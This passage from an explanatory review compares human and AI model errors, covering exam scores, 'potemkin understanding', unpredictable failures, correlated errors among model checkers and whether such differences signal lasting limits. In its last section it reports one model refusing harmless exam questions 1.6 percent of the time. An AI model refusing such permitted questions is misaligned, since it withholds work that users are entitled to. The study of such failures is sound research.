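The five best models averaged about 97 percent on a single try, but 86 percent when they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. Small differences in single-try accuracy became large under this stricter scoring.

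| Model | One try | All 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the rest came from questions that it got right on only some tries.

### Comparing people with models on the exam

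Individual people got 80.3 percent of their answers right on the 315 original questions and 90.8 percent on the 136 that the researchers kept. The 90.8 percent is not directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8 percent, because the way questions were selected affected both scores. The human score is probably too high, because the researchers used the same answers to choose which questions to keep. They also chose questions that models had failed. That probably hurt the 18 models in the final test less, because 16 of them came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. Neither score estimates how often people or models fail at easy tasks in daily life.

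Tasks that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. People did worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76 percent) and on reasoning and language (77 percent), and best on vision (84 percent). Models did best on mathematics and procedures (98 percent) and worst on vision (83 percent). Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. For example, people were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right.

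Only the order of the scores is comparable, because the human scores cover all 315 original questions and the model scores cover the 136 that remained. The five models that the researchers used while writing the questions showed the same order on all 315, so the different question sets don't explain the reversal.

The way the researchers chose questions might explain part of this pattern, though. If a model rarely fails at logic, a question writer may need an intricate puzzle to make it fail, and more people will get that puzzle wrong too. Models fail more often on simple pictures, so the writer can keep those questions easy. Choosing questions this way would make people and models struggle with different questions, even if everyday questions showed no such pattern. Studdiford and Lupyan found that on everyday text problems, people and a small model mostly had trouble with the same kinds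 of problem.

No person took the 16-answer test. If a person had a 90.8 percent chance of getting each answer right and the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 16 right would be about 21 percent. But people who get a question right once will probably get it right again. If they always did, only the four different questions would matter, and the chance would be about 68 percent. The models' errors certainly weren't independent. If they had been, the top five models would have averaged about 60 percent instead of 86. Boredom would lower people's scores. Showing that people are reliable in a way that models aren't would require an experiment in which people answer the variants repeatedly.

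Some of the human errors also resemble ones that people mock in models. When asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. Three of four left out or added a letter when asked to list the capital letters in a sentence.

### Whether an exam for people also works for models

Schools infer from a few correct answers that a student understands a whole concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inference may not work for models. It works for people because they misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions expose the mistake.

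A keystone is a minimal set of questions about a concept that, if all are answered correctly, rules out every misunderstanding a person might have. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the elaborate facades of Potemkin villages, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still has the concept wrong. This can happen only if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people do not.

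Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the definitions were right 94.2 percent of the time. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40 percent of the time both at writing new examples and at editing existing ones. They misclassified examples about 28 percent of the time, which is reported as 55 percent on a scale where 100 percent means guessing. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with words that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

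*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorize definitions they cannot use, and that the study has no human baseline. The missing baseline is a serious gap, because calling a definition a keystone is a claim about people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they believe no person who understood the concept would make, but they report no human scores on the tasks. The post's guess is that people would fail less often than the models. That seems likely for rhymes and less certain for game theory. The post also halves all three error rates to undo the scaling, but the study describes scaling only the classification rate, so the post probably understates the other two.

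The researchers answered part of the objection by making the keystone stricter. A model had to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. The models that passed did only modestly better on further examples.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether ten models, most of them newer, apply a concept the same way when producing something and when judging it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.89 when judging their own examples of a concept. In a harder test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is hard to distinguish from chance. But the more consistent models also repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had identified in medical answers.

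These results matter to a hospital that wants to use a model because it passed a medical exam. As Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge, the score still predicts how the model will do on similar exam questions. But treating patients is a different task, and the hospital should test the model on it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) raises the same worry about using models in place of human research participants. A model that responds like people in one scenario may not do so in a related one.

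Skeptics can't use this argument to show that models have a fundamental limit. If an exam for people is a poor measure of what a model understands, low scores are hard to interpret, as well as high ones. A model that can define a concept but not use it may need only practice in using it. The study cannot rule that out, because it did not involve training any of the models.

### Whether people can predict where a model will fail

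People judge what others can do from a little evidence, for example that a colleague who is good at calculus is probably good at algebra. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people seeing what a language model got right or wrong and judging where else it would succeed, across 79 tasks. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions that people chose to give them. Presumably, GPT-4's good answers had led people to trust it with questions it couldn't handle.

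Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, explain why the differences between human and model errors are a problem for safeguards. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff count the instruments after surgery. These precautions work because people's errors are fairly predictable. They cluster in subjects a person knows little about, and the person will often admit not knowing. Schneier and Sanders argue that a model's errors do not cluster and come with full confidence. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. They accept that some model errors are more human than they look. For example, small changes in wording affect people's answers to opinion polls as well as models' responses.

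The claim that errors do not cluster is too strong for current models. On Humanity's First Exam, 73 percent of wrong answers came from misreading a picture, so users can expect more errors on a crowded photograph than on an arithmetic problem. The claim holds up better at a finer scale. Within families of four questions that tested the same skill, a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the other three.

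Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 percent of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, compared with 14 percent for Google's models and 7 percent for OpenAI's. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so users can't tell from these figures whether a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, describe an error that few people would predict. They asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a web application for practicing chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, but most often they filled it with invalid positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was in check. The program had loaded a chess library that could have caught this. The researchers call such failures "alien." A novice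 programmer might have struggled with the board but would at least have checked that the endgames worked.

Unpredictable errors can make a model unusable even when its average score is good. Gans (2026) illustrates this in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* with a bridge that has equal numbers of 2-meter and 8-meter spans, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 meters, but the long spans make up 80 percent of the bridge, so the average span under a traveler's feet is 6.8 meters. A traveler who can accept at most 6 meters should stay off the bridge, even though the 5-meter average would make it look safe.

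Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters. The long spans still make up 80 percent of the bridge, so it is as uneven as before, but the average span underfoot falls to 3.4 meters and the traveler can now cross. An AI model can likewise become reliable enough to use without becoming easier to predict. A map of the supports would also have helped, because the traveler could have used the short spans from the start. In Gans's full model, the supports fall at random. Real developers can look for the widest gaps and fill those first, which would also make an AI model's performance more even.

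People's poor predictions of when a model will fail are a good reason to limit what it does unsupervised and to test it on each new kind of work. But those predictions depend on what users know about the model as well as on the model itself. Users could learn to predict its failures even if the model never changed, which would make it more useful without making it more capable.

### Whether several checkers make the same mistakes

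Differences between solvers can be useful, because one can catch another's mistakes. Suppose that three checkers each make an error on 10 percent of cases and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8 percent of cases:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong on 10 percent, and the second and third checkers add nothing.

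Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs of them agreed substantially even when both were wrong, especially if both were accurate overall. In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although the companies had announced no direct connection between the models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

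Models can give the same wrong answer without sharing a flaw. Some wrong options tempt nearly all models and people, and sometimes the answer key is wrong. As models improve, faulty questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors. This may partly explain why more accurate models agree more.

In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Shared errors probably contributed to the gap, but a vote can also score lower than the best model simply because it includes weaker models. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, which the study presents as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. That conclusion is doubtful because, if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

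How much models' errors overlap also depends on the task. In one family of spatial questions on Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they seldom failed the other three. The overlap was much smaller in the picture tests by Kang and colleagues. Of 518 questions that people answered correctly when they knew the question in advance, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven strongest models. A company that wants to use several models as checkers should therefore measure the overlap on its own tasks.

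A person may be a better check on a model than a second model is. If a person and a model are each right 90 percent of the time and their κ is 0.068, as it was for people and ResNet-50, both will be wrong on only 1.6 percent of questions. If two models have the same accuracy but a κ of 0.711, as ResNet-50 and CORnet-S did, both will be wrong on 7.4 percent. This assumes the person answers independently, because someone who sees the model's answer first may just accept it.

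Schneier and Sanders suggest that researchers could train models to make more human-like mistakes, which existing safeguards could handle. These mistakes would be easier to predict, but a human reviewer would be more likely to make the same ones and so fail to catch them.

Shared errors can cause a safety system that relies on several models to fail, but they don't limit how accurate later models can become. If models share a mistake because they learned from the same text, developers may be able to remove it from all of them by correcting that text. The correlation among today's models would be the same whether the cause was easy or impossible to remove.

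### Whether a difference predicts a lasting limit

A mistake that people never make probably has a cause that people don't share. Such a mistake is a better starting point for arguing that an AI limitation is fundamental than a mistake that everyone makes, but its cause may be easy to remove. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6 percent of the time on Humanity's First Exam, which lowered its 16-answer score from 67.4 to 63.0 percent. People would be unlikely to refuse such harmless questions. But Anthropic can adjust what its models refuse, and refusals fell from 1.9 percent with Claude Fable 5.1 to 0.6 percent with Fable 5.2.

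Vision errors seemed harder to fix, because extra reasoning hardly helped. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its 16-answer score fell by 42.4 points on mathematics and procedures but only 3.1 points on vision. Still, newer models did much better on vision than the ones they replaced.

| Model | All 16 answers, vision |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.5% |
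| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 90.2% |

More reasoning was not the remedy, but something else that Anthropic and OpenAI changed evidently was.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a far larger gap. On 85 visual problems, such as counting the regions in a picture, three people averaged 96.1 percent. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, solved 10.6 percent. Human error can't explain a gap that large, which is good evidence that those models lacked something people have. The test dates from July 2026, before any of the models in the table above came out, so it can't show how much of the gap remains.

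Mineault and colleagues attribute alien errors in general to training data that leave out much of human thought. Models learn mainly from what people write and publish, which rarely records private steps such as noticing that a plan isn't working. The researchers propose training models on recordings of people thinking aloud, on eye movements and on brain activity. If they are right, developers could remove the errors without abandoning neural networks. They cite studies in which brain recordings improved models of sound and video, but nobody has yet shown that such training prevents failures like the invalid chess positions.

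Models can also stay unlike people while becoming much more capable. On the altered pictures, the error consistency between networks and people did not rise with the networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs. The errors of AlexNet, from 2012, were about as human-like as those of much more accurate networks. Mineault and colleagues calculate that the length of tasks that models complete half the time grew 240-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos, although models' success still falls faster with task length than people's does. Both increases would be hard to explain if being unlike people implied a ceiling on ability.

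To use a difference between human and model errors as evidence of a fundamental limit, a skeptic would have to find its cause, show that changing the cause changes the errors, and explain why developers cannot change that cause within deep learning. Kang and colleagues took such a step by reducing the visual detail given to Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy fell from 88 to 76 percent. Its errors had most resembled those of people who knew the question before they saw the picture, but now most resembled those of people who learned it afterward. The model had probably been using the extra detail to search for what the question asked about, though the lower accuracy could explain part of the change. Developers can usually supply more detail, so this finding supports an optimist more than a skeptic.

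Lakretz and colleagues came closer to showing a limit when they traced their recurrent networks' trouble with nested sentences to a few units. But the limit was specific to that kind of network, and transformers later handled such sentences well.
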